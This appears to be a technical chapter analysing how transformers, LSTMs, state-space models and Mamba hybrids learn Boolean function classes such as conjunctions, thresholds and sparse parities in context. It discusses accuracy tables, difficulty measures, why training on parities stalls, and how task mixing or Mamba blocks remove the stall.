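The theoretical limits don't rule out an accurate learner on strings of 10 to 50 bits, so only training can show which classes a transformer learns in practice. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and four other kinds of network from scratch on random examples of each class. Every network stayed near chance on parities but learned something on the other classes, though how much varied widely.

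The transformers had 1, 2, 6, 12 or 16 layers and a width of 256 or 512 (the length of the vector at each position), for a total of roughly one to fifty million weights. A grid search covered these sizes, the number of attention heads, two ways of encoding positions and seven learning rates, and the published results come from the best model for each function class. The learning rate mattered most and depth had some effect, while width and the number of heads made little difference. Training ran for 30,000 to 500,000 steps, with new functions and new strings at every step. For conjunctions, the loss settled after about 20,000 steps.

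The LSTM, the oldest of the other networks, reads the prompt one position at a time and carries forward a fixed-size state. DSS, a state-space model, also updates a fixed-size state, but by a linear rule. Hyena replaces attention with long convolutions, which are learned weighted sums over earlier positions. RetNet can run either like attention or like a recurrent network. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the last string of the prompt. "Small network" is the feedforward baseline.

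| Class | Bits | Strings | Averaging | Nearest neighbour | Small network | DSS | RetNet | LSTM | Hyena | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 28 | 70 | 68.2 | 81.3 | 94.0 | 97.2 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Disjunctions | 28 | 70 | 67.5 | 80.3 | 93.4 | 97.5 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sparse disjunctions | 50 | 70 | 70.4 | 71.7 | 91.2 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
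| 3-clause CNF | 28 | 100 | 66.6 | 79.6 | 91.5 | 93.3 | 91.5 | 94.3 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| 3-term DNF | 28 | 100 | 70.3 | 80.4 | 90.9 | 94.7 | 92.9 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
| Majority of a subset | 28 | 100 | 80.9 | 67.8 | 84.0 | 90.7 | 89.6 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Threshold functions | 28 | 70 | 70.7 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 72.4 | 72.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 85.3 |
| Integer halfspaces | 20 | 70 | 81.7 | 70.0 | 90.6 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 84.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
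| Nearest-neighbour task | 10 | 100 | 66.6 | 100.0 | – | 81.5 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 85.5 | 100.0 |

Accuracy differences of a point or less mean little here. Bhattamishra and colleagues report a standard deviation within 0.5 for every entry, but sampling 1,280 prompts alone gives a standard error of about one point at 85 per cent accuracy and 0.6 points at 95 per cent. They call accuracy above 95 per cent near-perfect. The transformer is well above 95 per cent on conjunctions and both kinds of disjunction, but its DNF and CNF results are too close to 95 per cent to tell whether they exceed it. Its accuracy levels off lower on majorities, thresholds and halfspaces. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe it as better than the baselines on these three classes. It does beat averaging and nearest neighbour, but the small network beats it on thresholds and halfspaces.

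### Networks without attention

On most of the function classes, the networks without attention do about as well as the transformer, and the table shows no clear difference between Hyena and the transformer on any of them. Learning from examples in a prompt therefore doesn't depend on attention. For conjunctions, a network with a fixed-size state can run Valiant's elimination algorithm, which stores only which of the 56 literals are still possible and updates that list one example at a time.

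The nearest-neighbour task requires much more memory. Any earlier string may be the closest to the next one, so a learner has to keep all of them. By the end of the prompt, that means 99 strings of ten bits with their labels, or more than a thousand bits. An attention head can score each string in place by its similarity to the query and copy the label of the best match. The transformer reaches 100 per cent on this task, and the other four networks reach between 79 and 91 per cent.

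*Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models* (Bhattamishra, 2026) proves a general form of this difference. As the number of stored items grows, a transformer can carry out the nearest-neighbour algorithm at an exponentially smaller size than a recurrent network. This result concerns what the networks can represent. The trained networks show a matching gap, but they were large enough that limited memory may not fully explain it.

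On threshold functions, DSS and RetNet score about 72 and 73 per cent, below the nearest-neighbour baseline. The LSTM also has a fixed-size state but scores 84 per cent, so limited memory alone can't explain the gap, and Bhattamishra and colleagues offer no explanation. They also ran the linear regression task of Garg and colleagues, where the LSTM and DSS had trouble matching the transformer.

The accuracies have stayed the same since the first preprint in 2023, and Bhattamishra reprints them in his thesis. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the whole comparison.

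### How close the transformer comes to the optimum

Bhattamishra and colleagues write in their abstract that transformers "can nearly match the optimal learning algorithm" on the simpler tasks. The evidence is two plots that compare the transformer's learning curves for conjunctions and disjunctions with those of Valiant's algorithm. Both methods reach near-perfect accuracy after about the same number of examples, around 30 for conjunctions, and the transformer is more accurate over the first few.

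Elimination is optimal only in the sense that the number of examples it needs grows with n as slowly as possible. Another algorithm could still need half as many. The optimal learner is also more accurate than elimination early in the prompt, and so is the transformer. As Bhattamishra and colleagues point out, this shows that the transformer has learned something about how the prompts are generated, but it doesn't show how much of the optimal learner's advantage the transformer achieves.

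A direct comparison would plot the optimal learner's curve. For conjunctions, this requires a sum over 22 trillion functions, which doesn't split into one factor per variable because a negative example rules out combinations of literals rather than single literals. Sampling could still approximate the sum. For a range of regression and related problems, *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) compares transformers with the exact Bayesian predictor where a computer can evaluate it, and with a Markov chain Monte Carlo estimate (an average over randomly sampled candidate functions) where it can't. The transformers' errors match the Bayesian predictor's, and so do the weights of the functions that their predictions imply.

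*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) takes the comparison further for Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Its transformers behave like one of four explicit Bayesian predictors, depending on the stage of training and the number of training chains. The predictors differ in the statistic they compute from the sequence and in their prior, which for some covers only the training chains. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the Boolean classes.

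Bhattamishra and colleagues looked for signs that the model learns by elimination. They trained a transformer on conjunctions without negated variables and, after every example, queried it with n special strings. The i-th string has a 0 in position i and a 1 everywhere else, so a conjunction labels it 0 exactly when it contains $x_i$. If the model is using a conjunction, its n answers together show which one. Over 1,000 prompts of 70 examples each, the extracted conjunction started with all the variables and lost them as positive examples appeared. It ended at the correct rule in over 95 per cent of prompts and almost never lost a variable that was in the correct rule. Variables disappeared sooner when the prompt contained more positive examples.

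This looks a lot like elimination, but the beginning of the curve is weak evidence for it. Before seeing any examples, a model can do little better than predict 0, the more common label, and predicting 0 on every special string counts in the test as a conjunction of all the variables. The later part of the curve is stronger evidence about the algorithm. Elimination and the optimal learner both drop a variable as soon as a positive example contradicts it, whereas the transformer often waited for several positive examples and then dropped a number of variables together.

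### Prior training on the class

With 69 labelled examples of a conjunction, the small network classifies 94.0 per cent of new strings correctly and the transformer classifies them all correctly. Many functions fit 69 points in 28 dimensions, and the one gradient descent favours may give some weight to irrelevant bits. For a learner restricted to conjunctions, about ten positive examples almost determine the function. The LSTM and Hyena also reach 100 per cent, so the advantage comes from earlier training on conjunctions, not from the transformer's design. The hint in the rebalanced inputs may also contribute.

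Garg and colleagues saw the same effect with real numbers. When most coefficients of the hidden linear function were zero, their transformer did better than least squares, which makes no use of sparsity, and about as well as the Lasso, a regression method built for sparse functions. This suggests that a fair baseline for conjunctions would be an algorithm designed for them, such as elimination, over which the transformer has almost no advantage.

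### Plateaus below 95 per cent

After 99 examples, the transformer's accuracy on majorities is 91.5 per cent, about eight points below that of an optimal learner given the same examples. The optimal learner's accuracy can be estimated by hand. A typical hidden subset has eight bits. Adding one bit, removing one or swapping one for another gives 188 neighbouring subsets, and the majority over each of them disagrees with the hidden majority on 35 strings in 256, or 13.7 per cent. The chance that a given neighbour fits 99 random examples is $0.863^{99}$, less than one in a million. More distant subsets are more numerous, but they disagree so much more often that they add very little to the chance that a wrong subset fits. The hidden subset is therefore nearly always the only one that fits all 99 examples, and the optimal learner is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

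A method that examines one bit at a time needs less computation but can't close that gap. With bits and labels written as ±1, each of the eight relevant bits has a correlation of 0.27 with the label, and the sampling error over 99 examples is 0.10. A learner that sorted the bits by their separate correlations would misjudge two or three of the 28. To identify the subset with certainty, the learner has to test whole candidate subsets against all the examples. The transformer's accuracy lies between the averaging baseline's 80.9 per cent and what such a joint search would achieve.

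The same kind of count is less conclusive for thresholds. A typical function has about 19 non-zero weights, the functions closest to it disagree with it on only about 9 per cent of strings, and by a rough estimate several wrong functions fit all 69 examples. The optimal learner may well score below 100 per cent, but it can't score below the small network, which reaches 89.6 per cent without any training on the class. The transformer scores 85.3 per cent, at least four points below what the examples allow. The gap on halfspaces is about the same, 86.4 against 90.6. Bhattamishra and colleagues chose the best of 24 settings for the small network, which raises its score slightly, but probably not by four points.

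The transformer's accuracy of about 95 per cent on DNFs and CNFs is hard to judge. The small network scores lower, at about 91 per cent on both, so the comparison gives no evidence that the transformer could do better, and no one has worked out how well the best possible learner would do with 99 examples.

### Changed conditions

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested the conjunction model on longer rules than those it was trained on. They doubled the inclusion rate from 30 to 60 per cent, so that a typical rule on 28 bits had 17 literals, and the model still performed well. This result is consistent with elimination, which does not use the inclusion rate and works more easily on longer rules because there are fewer irrelevant literals to remove. It is also consistent with an optimal learner that has the wrong prior, since a modest error in the prior stops mattering after a few examples.

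Accuracy fell when rules contained more than 80 per cent of the variables. The positive strings in such a prompt agree on at least 22 of their 28 bits, while random strings agree with them on about half. Copying the label of the nearest earlier string would therefore be almost perfectly accurate, and elimination would have only a few literals to remove. A model that ran either algorithm in full would do better on these prompts than on ordinary ones. The transformer seems to have learned to imitate elimination only for rules of about the lengths it was trained on.

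Another test flipped 10 per cent of the labels in every training prompt but evaluated the networks on clean prompts. All five kinds of network still learned conjunctions. Strict elimination would have been useless during that training, because in a prompt of 70 strings, about five negative ones would carry the label 1, and those five alone would remove about 97 per cent of the literals in the true rule. The networks must have learned a procedure that tolerates some contradictory examples and also works when there are none. Because the test prompts were clean, the result doesn't show how accurate the networks are when the prompt contains errors.

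A model trained only on threshold functions reached over 90 per cent accuracy on conjunctions by the end of the prompt, higher than its accuracy on threshold functions. With bits as ±1, a conjunction of s literals is a threshold function that is true when the sum of the literals exceeds s − 1. A conjunction of eight or nine literals therefore needs a bound of 7 or 8, but the bounds in training ranged only from −3 to 3. Bhattamishra and colleagues take the accuracy on conjunctions as a sign that the learned algorithm extends to higher bounds.

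However, a learner could reach an accuracy "over 90" without extending to higher bounds. Suppose it found the right literals but never used a bound above 3. With eight literals, it would wrongly accept any string that satisfies six or seven of them, which is 36 random strings in 256. It would make no mistakes on the positive strings, which make up 30 per cent of the prompt. Averaged over the conjunction lengths in the test, it would score about 93 per cent. To tell whether a transformer uses higher bounds, one would have to check whether its errors fall on strings that nearly satisfy the rule.

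Bhattamishra and colleagues tested transformers on prompts longer than those used in training, going from 60 to 100 examples for conjunctions and from 80 to 160 for DNFs. Models that added a separate code to each absolute position performed poorly on the longer prompts, while models with no position codes, in which each position has access to the earlier ones, continued to work well. Neither elimination nor the optimal learner depends on the order of the examples, so for these classes a model loses little by having no position codes.

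### A fixed set of training prompts

To find out how many training prompts a model needs, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained models repeatedly on a fixed set of between 128 and 16,384 prompts, then tested them on new conjunctions and new strings. The strings were 14, 28 or 42 bits long. With 4,096 prompts, both transformers and LSTMs came close to perfect accuracy, and adding layers made almost no difference. Accuracy stays below 100 per cent because it is averaged over all positions in the prompt, including the first ones, where even the optimal learner has to guess.

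The trained networks learned a procedure that works on new 28-bit conjunctions, although they trained on only 4,096 of the 22 trillion in the class. They didn't behave like the memorising predictors for Markov chains. A learner of that kind, which gave prior weight only to the training functions, would be optimal on the training prompts, but a few positive examples of a new conjunction would leave it with no candidates.

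### A proposed measure of difficulty

The size of a class does not predict how well transformers learn it. Neither does its VC dimension, the largest number of strings that the functions in a class can label in every possible way. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that conjunctions and parities both have a VC dimension proportional to n, yet transformers learn the first and not the second. They propose a different measure, the average correlation between two functions drawn from the class. With labels written as ±1, it is

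$$P(F) = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{f_1,f_2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f_1(x)\,f_2(x)\big]\Big|$$

where x is a uniformly random string. They estimated it from 1,000 functions and 10,000 strings per class. The second column of the table below has their values, as fractions of 1. They fall from 0.95 to nearly 0 in almost the same order as the accuracies.

| Class | Reported P(F), uniform strings | Same quantity for the training prompts | Transformer accuracy |
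|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 0.952 | 0.16 | 100.0 |
| Disjunctions | 0.953 | 0.16 | 100.0 |
| Sparse disjunctions | 0.771 | 0.08 | 99.9 |
| 3-clause CNF | 0.519 | 0.03 | 95.1 |
| 3-term DNF | 0.507 | 0.01 | 95.2 |
| Majority of a subset | 0.207 | 0.21 | 91.5 |
| Threshold functions | 0.006 | 0.01 | 85.3 |
| Integer halfspaces | 0.001 | 0.00 | 86.4 |

Changing the order of the averages shows what the formula measures. For a fixed string x, the draws of $f_1$ and $f_2$ are independent, so the average of their product is the square of the mean label $m(x) = \mathbb{E}_f[f(x)]$. Therefore

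$$P(F) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[m(x)^2\big]$$

P(F) is high when one can guess the label of a string before seeing any examples. A random conjunction gives a uniformly random string the label 1 with probability $0.85^{28}$, about 1 per cent, so the mean label is −0.98 and P(F) comes out at 0.96, close to the reported value. (For disjunctions of three literals, the same calculation gives 0.56, well below the reported 0.77. The published description does not account for the difference.)

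For the first five classes, though, the networks never trained on uniform strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues mention this weakness of the measure, and it turns out to be serious. In the rebalanced conjunction prompts, 70 per cent of the labels are 0. Plain and negated literals are equally common, so every string is equally likely to have the label 1, and m(x) is −0.4 everywhere, which gives a square of 0.16. The third column of the table applies this reasoning to the other rebalanced classes, using the accuracy of the null classifier. Majorities now have the highest value, although transformers learn them less well than any of the rebalanced classes. Much of the original ordering reflects how unbalanced the labels would have been on uniform strings.

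The measure fails at the lower end for another reason. Halfspaces, thresholds and parities all score almost 0, yet the transformer gets about 86 per cent on halfspaces and thresholds and only about 50 per cent on parities. In a symmetric class, positive and negative correlations cancel. The class contains the weight vectors w and −w with the same probability, and the two functions give opposite labels on nearly every string. Two halfspaces can therefore be strongly correlated, positively or negatively, even though the average over all pairs is close to zero.

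Squaring each correlation before averaging prevents the cancellation. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) introduces a measure of this kind, called cross-predictability:

$$\mathrm{CP}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{f_1,f_2}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}[f_1(x)\,f_2(x)]\big)^2\Big]$$

On uniform strings, a random parity over all n bits has cross-predictability $2^{-n}$, the same as a completely random function. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) uses cross-predictability to explain failures of gradient descent. Training moves a network towards functions that correlate better with the target, but if the class has negligible cross-predictability, no function the network can reach is likely to correlate noticeably with the target. With any noise in the gradients, training then makes little progress. Like the statistical query bound, this argument is about learning one fixed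 function in the weights.

Cross-predictability does not sort the Boolean tasks correctly by difficulty either. Two random halfspaces on 20 bits have an average squared correlation of about 0.02. For Parity-(10,2), two random draws are the same function once in 45 times and are otherwise uncorrelated, so the average is 0.022. By this measure the two tasks are equally hard. But in a halfspace, every bit with a non-zero weight correlates with the label, and simple averaging gets 81.7 per cent of labels right, while in an XOR of two bits, no single bit carries any information about the label. Both measures compare whole functions with each other, so neither reflects how the label relates to single bits.

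Sensitivity comes closer to separating the classes transformers learn from those they don't. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) considers strings on which no single bit flip changes the output. It proves that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has a significant number of these strings, and that functions without any are unlearnable. Parities have none, while conjunctions, majorities and halfspaces typically have many, so the criterion correctly separates parities from the other three. However, the theorem applies to a network that maps one string to one label. In context, the network's output depends on the whole prompt, so changing the examples can change the query's predicted label even when no flip within the query would.

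## Training on sparse parities: the failure and its possible causes

On parities, the networks learned nothing from the examples. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and the four other kinds of network on three parity classes, with 140 strings in each prompt. The table gives percentage accuracy on the last string, after 139 labelled examples. Its first row gives the best accuracy a model could reach while ignoring the examples.

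| Predictor | Parity-(10,2) | Parity-(20,3) | All parities on 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess without examples | 55.5 | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Transformer | 53.7 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| Hyena | 52.0 | 47.6 | 51.1 |
| RetNet | 48.7 | 51.1 | 50.3 |
| LSTM | 51.1 | 50.0 | 49.6 |
| DSS | 49.7 | 51.2 | 47.8 |
| Small network | 100.0 | 50.2 | 50.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.7 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| Averaging | 48.5 | 50.7 | 50.6 |

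Random guessing on 1,280 test prompts has a standard error of 1.4 points, and all but one of the scores of the five trained networks lie within two standard errors of 50 per cent. The exception is the transformer's 53.7 per cent on Parity-(10,2), but a model can score that much without using the examples, by giving each string its most common label across the 45 functions in the class. The string of ten 0s has the label 0 under all 45 functions, a string with a single 1 has the label 0 under 36, and a string with five 1s has the label 1 under 25. Always choosing the most common label is right 55.5 per cent of the time. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, observed training and test accuracies of about 55 per cent on this class, and found that a stalled network's predictions closely match those of this strategy.

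The failure on Parity-(10,2) is therefore not a failure to generalise. Each of the 45 functions labels tens of thousands of training prompts, so a test prompt combines new strings with a function that appeared many times in training. A network could succeed by storing all 45 functions in its weights and checking them against the examples, but training doesn't find even this solution.

The transformer also fails to learn a cruder method, which is to copy the label of the closest example. With 139 random examples of ten bits, the closest one matches the query exactly about 13 per cent of the time, is one bit away 65 per cent of the time and is two bits away 22 per cent of the time. An example one bit away has the same label unless the differing bit is one of the two relevant bits, so its label is right 80 per cent of the time. At two bits away, the label is right 64 per cent of the time. Copying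 the closest label should therefore succeed about 79 per cent of the time, near the 81.7 per cent in the table (the exact figure depends on how the baseline treats ties and how many neighbours it uses). The same architecture reached 100 per cent on the nearest-neighbour task, also with ten-bit strings. So training on that task can produce a transformer that would get roughly 80 per cent on Parity-(10,2), but training on the parities themselves doesn't.

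The two larger classes are less informative because the simple methods fail there too. On Parity-(20,3), nearest neighbour gets 55.3 per cent and the small network gets 50.2. Only a learner that searches the class or solves the equations could do well with 139 examples. Parity-(10,2) is the puzzling case because two standard methods solve it at least partly and the transformer does not.

### Near-zero gradients

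Bhattamishra and colleagues plotted the mean gradient of the attention and feedforward parameters during training. On Parity-(10,2), the gradient fell to almost zero within a few iterations and the loss stayed flat. On conjunctions, the gradients stayed further from zero and the loss fell. They do not establish why.

The mean gradient over many parameters can be small because positive and negative entries cancel, though the flat loss suggests that the useful part of the gradient is small too. Small gradients alone needn't stop training. The optimiser Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its typical recent size, so a uniformly tiny gradient still produces steps of normal size. But these steps make no progress if the gradient's average over batches is small compared with its random variation between them.

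A simplified attention head shows how this can happen with parities. Write bits and labels as ±1, and suppose that earlier layers have already attached each label to its string. For a query x, the head gives example i a weight proportional to $e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x}$ and outputs the weighted average of the labels. At $\beta = 0$ all examples count equally, and as $\beta$ grows the head approaches nearest-neighbour prediction. If the hidden function is the parity of k bits and the prompt holds many random examples, the irrelevant bits cancel out, each relevant bit contributes a factor of $\tanh\beta$, and the output is close to

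$$y\,\tanh^k\beta$$

where y is the correct label. When the label is a single bit (k = 1), the output grows in proportion to $\beta$, so a slight preference for similar strings already lowers the loss. For k = 2 it grows like $\beta^2$, and its slope at $\beta = 0$ is zero. At $\beta = 0.1$ the output is about 0.1 for one bit, 0.01 for two and 0.001 for three. A network that starts with almost uniform attention therefore gets almost no push towards comparing strings. A real transformer starts with random comparison matrices instead of a single $\beta$, which probably makes the initial signal even weaker.

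Conjunctions, majorities and halfspaces correlate with single bits, so they give a signal proportional to $\beta$. The nearest-neighbour task also gives such a signal, because the correct label is always that of the most similar string and any extra weight on that string helps. This would explain why a transformer can learn nearest-neighbour prediction from that task but not from parities, even though the procedure would help on both.

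The three-layer construction for Parity-(10,2) has a similar problem, because its parts lower the loss only once all of them are in place.

### Sample size, capacity and statistical queries

Too few examples can't be the cause on Parity-(10,2), where the small network gets every test string right after training on the same 139.

The three-layer construction rules out a lack of capacity as the cause, and training can find weights that work. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* reports that a standard transformer learns sparse parities in context when it also gets intermediate labels. Kim and colleagues had the same success with only final labels by changing what else the network trains on.

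A more plausible explanation is that parities are hard for statistical query learners, but this doesn't fit Parity-(10,2), which the small network solves by gradient descent. The small network also fails on Parity-(20,3), so a limit on gradient-based procedures could matter more there, though attention doesn't restrict a transformer to such procedures.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought (2024)* proves that learning a randomly chosen parity is hard for any differentiable model that must learn it from a gradient averaged over the examples. Such a gradient carries information about relations between examples only indirectly, whereas the examples in a prompt are part of the network's input.

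Statistical query bounds don't explain why training the weights stalls either, because the training target is the same in every batch. As Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, the usual bounds imply only that every algorithm does badly on some parity, so they can't explain why a particular one, such as the parity of all the bits, is hard to learn in practice. Shoshani and Shamir prove that, for a single fixed parity on more than some minimal number of bits, gradient descent with small perturbations on a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns nothing meaningful about the target. The theorem covers neither transformers nor prompts, and a parity of two bits is much smaller than the parities for which such results matter. A proof that in-context training must stall would also need to apply to a single fixed target.

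Even for single parities, the outcome depends on the starting weights. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* proves that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities from a suitable initialisation, although gradient descent with a little added noise can't do so in polynomial time. In its experiment with a random initialisation, the network fitted its training set but did no better than chance on new inputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues found in their 2022 experiments that ordinary training of a transformer often succeeds when the hidden parity is sparse and never changes. These results make the starting weights and the training data more likely causes of the failure than a general inability of gradient descent to learn parities.

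### Training on several tasks at once

Kim and colleagues showed that a standard transformer can learn sparse parities in context from final labels alone if it trains on other function classes at the same time. They used a 12-layer network of width 256 and prompts of 120 examples, each with ten bits or ten real numbers as input. The tasks were two- and three-bit parities and four kinds of regression: linear, sparse linear (with three non-zero coefficients), quadratic, and linear followed by a LeakyReLU, which halves negative values. Each batch held 64 prompts, divided equally among the tasks in the mixture.

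The table shows the average number of steps until accuracy on the last string passed 95 per cent or, for linear regression, until the error fell below 0.2. Each entry averages over the mixtures of that size that contain the task, with three random seeds per mixture.

| Tasks in the mixture | Parity-(10,2) | Parity-(10,3) | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not within 1,000,000 | not within 1,000,000 | 41,100 |
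| 2 | 43,900 | 82,600 | 15,800 |
| 3 | 7,100 | 14,900 | 5,800 |
| 4 | 5,500 | 10,500 | 4,500 |
| 5 | 3,900 | 8,000 | 3,900 |
| 6 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2,400 |

When trained on Parity-(10,2) alone, the network failed to learn it in a million steps, or 64 million prompts. When trained on a mixture of all six tasks, with the same optimiser and learning rate, the same network learned the parities in 3,000 steps, which included only about 32,000 parity prompts. Neither a shortage of parity prompts nor a network too weak for the task can explain a difference this large. The network also learned the parities in 2,900 steps when half of the prompts came from Parity-(10,2) and the rest from four other tasks.

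Training on a single regression task also begins with a long plateau, after which the loss falls suddenly. Kim and colleagues found that during a plateau, the network uses the examples to recognise which task the prompt comes from but not to work out the hidden function. It then gives the best answer possible without that function. For Parity-(10,2), that answer is right 55 per cent of the time. By this account, the parity runs are stuck in the same phase as the early regression runs, and nobody has trained them for long enough to see whether they would leave it.

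To explain the speed-up, Kim and colleagues propose that the tasks share a structure, that learning this structure causes the plateau, and that training on several tasks together makes that structure easier to learn. They tested this by training a network on one task until it left the plateau, then continuing on another task. Networks trained first on linear, quadratic or sparse linear regression had a shorter plateau on new tasks. Parities could not be used as the first task because no parity run left the plateau.

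The calculation with $\tanh^k\beta$ suggests that the common structure could be the comparison of inputs. In regression, comparing inputs lowers the loss from the start of training, and once $\beta$ is above zero, the loss on parities has a usable slope as well. But another experiment by Kim and colleagues is evidence against this as the full explanation. They trained a network on a retrieval task, where the prompt lists keys with their values, then repeats one key, and the network must give that key's value. This requires a head that finds a matching input and copies what follows, often called an induction head. After 105,000 steps, the network had left the plateau on the version with bit strings, but starting from this network didn't noticeably shorten the plateaus on the other Boolean tasks. If parity training lacked only the ability to compare strings, this start should have helped a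 great deal. Kim and colleagues conclude that the shared structure isn't just an induction head, and they haven't identified what it is.

They also modeled the effect without prompts, using a two-layer network that learns 15 outputs that all depend on the same ten hidden features of a 150-dimensional input. When the output weights come from 15 different distributions, the plateau is much shorter than when they all come from one. The analogy supports the idea that varied uses of a feature make it easier to find, but it doesn't show which feature the transformer is missing.

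The effect also appears with words. In one task, five examples show which of four words in a list to select, and a transformer trained only on this task stayed on the plateau for over 180,000 steps. Adding a version with lists of two words cut this to 3,200. But when a task with languages generated by random automata was combined with quadratic regression, only the regression plateau became shorter, so Kim and colleagues claim only a general tendency. They suggest that the variety of natural text may make language models easier to train in the same way, but their small synthetic tasks can't establish this.

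### Mamba and hybrid networks

Changing the architecture can also remove the failure. Park, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, trained transformers and several state-space models separately on Parity-(10,2), again with prompts of 140 strings. Each network had 12 layers, a width of 256 and about ten million parameters, and trained for up to 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts per step. The transformer stayed at chance, even with 24 layers, a width of 768 and a million steps.

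Mamba, a state-space model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, learned the task, and two layers were enough. Park and colleagues then combined it with attention in three ways:

- The Standard Hybrid replaces each feedforward block of a transformer with a Mamba block.
- MambaFormer does the same and adds a Mamba block at the very start, in place of the codes for position.
- The third network is an ordinary transformer with one Mamba block at the start and no position codes.

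All three learned the parities. By the median over five random seeds, MambaFormer was about as fast as Mamba, and the transformer with a single Mamba block was almost as fast. The Standard Hybrid was much slower, although it has more Mamba blocks than that transformer. The most important factor seems to be having a Mamba block process the input before the first attention layer.

When Park and colleagues had the networks retrieve vectors from a list of 32 pairs, Mamba made large errors and the transformer almost none. This is consistent with Mamba having a fixed-size memory, while attention lets the transformer look back at every pair. A fixed-size memory is no obstacle on Parity-(10,2), because a learner needs only 45 bits to record which candidate parities still fit the examples. MambaFormer did well on both retrieval and parities.

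Kim and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote this work, saw the 55 per cent plateau on Parity-(10,2) in Mamba and Hyena too, and mixing tasks also shortened it in those models. Mamba thus appears to go through the same early phase as the transformer but to leave it sooner.

### Mamba's gating and the limits of the ablation

A state-space model keeps a memory h and updates it at each position t:

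$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

In S4, an older model of this type, A, B and C are the same at every position. Mamba computes them from the current input, so it can store some inputs and skip others. Oh, Huang and Suzuki (2025), in *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning*, write a simplified Mamba layer in a form that makes this easy to follow. Let $z_j$ be the vector at position j, which contains both a string and its label. The layer computes a gate between 0 and 1,

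$$g_j = \sigma(w \cdot z_j + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. It multiplies the existing memory by $1 - g_j$ and adds the new input with weight $g_j$. At position l, the output is

$$o_l = \sum_{j \le l} g_j \prod_{k=j+1}^{l} (1-g_k)\; z_j \,\big(z_j^{\top} M z_l\big)$$

with M a learned matrix. The last bracket measures how well position j matches the current one, as in attention but without the exponential. The gates determine how much of position j has survived. If every gate is 0.05, an input keeps about 36 per cent of its initial weight after 20 further positions.

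Oh and colleagues prove that a network with one such layer can use the examples in a prompt to learn functions of the form $g_*(\beta \cdot x)$, where $\beta$ is now a hidden direction. They identify the nonlinear gate as the essential part. Parities of two bits have this form, since with bits as ±1 and $z = (x_a + x_b)/\sqrt{2}$, the parity is $z^2 - 1$. But the theorem concerns real-valued Gaussian inputs, and there are three reasons to doubt that it explains the success on parities.

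In the theorem, the gate helps by transforming the labels nonlinearly. If a label y can only be 1 or −1, any function of it can be written as c + dy for constants c and d, so the gate can't help in this way. Park and colleagues also tested S4-Mamba, which keeps Mamba's overall structure but uses the fixed matrices of S4. It has no input-dependent gates of the kind in the formula, yet it learned Parity-(10,2) about as well as Mamba. According to Oh and colleagues, Mamba needs about as many examples as a transformer with ordinary nonlinear attention, so their theory doesn't predict that one should succeed where the other fails.

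Another part of the proof may be more relevant to parities. Oh and colleagues give the layer the pairwise products of the input's coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves. For bits written as ±1, these products are the XORs of all pairs. A layer can then average $y_j x_{j,a} x_{j,b}$ over the examples for each pair, multiply each average by that pair's product in the query, and add up the results. On Parity-(10,2), the hidden pair contributes the correct label with weight 1. The other 44 pairs add noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{44/139}$, or 0.56, so the sign of the sum is right about 96 per cent of the time. When such a layer is trained from a small initial weight, the training signal is proportional to that weight, without the vanishing slope of the similarity head.

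A Mamba block can compute these products itself because it multiplies two branches computed from its input, in addition to applying the gates in the formula. Oh and colleagues note that a simple gated linear unit, which also multiplies two linear functions of the input, can compute their embedding. They cite a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues in which such units let linear-attention transformers learn polynomials in context. An initial Mamba block may therefore supply the attention layers with XORs that a standard transformer must build up through its feedforward blocks.

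Park and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation, but they fit others too. When they add a Mamba block at the start of a transformer, they introduce multiplication, a short convolution that mixes each position with the few before it, and a recurrent memory, and they remove the position codes. The convolution could matter because it joins each label with its string, which the network must also do before it can test any candidate. S4-Mamba's success shows that input-dependent selection isn't required. Park and colleagues suggest that convolution or multiplicative gating is responsible instead, and that sequential computation also helps.

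The earlier results make each of these suggestions harder to accept on its own. The LSTM and DSS are recurrent, the LSTM has multiplicative gates, and Hyena combines convolutions with multiplication, yet all three stayed near chance when Bhattamishra and colleagues trained them. Their grid search also covered two positional encodings, and no setting worked for the transformer. Either the model needs a particular combination or order of these parts, or training details such as the learning rate differed enough between the two studies to explain the different results.

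Separate runs could distinguish these possibilities. One transformer could start with only a short convolution, another with only a gated linear unit, and a third could receive the 45 pairwise products as additional inputs. Park and colleagues do not identify which component is responsible. They compared optimisers only on linear regression, where AdamW with a learning-rate schedule helped Mamba and MambaFormer more than the transformer, so it is also unknown whether that change would get a transformer off the parity plateau.

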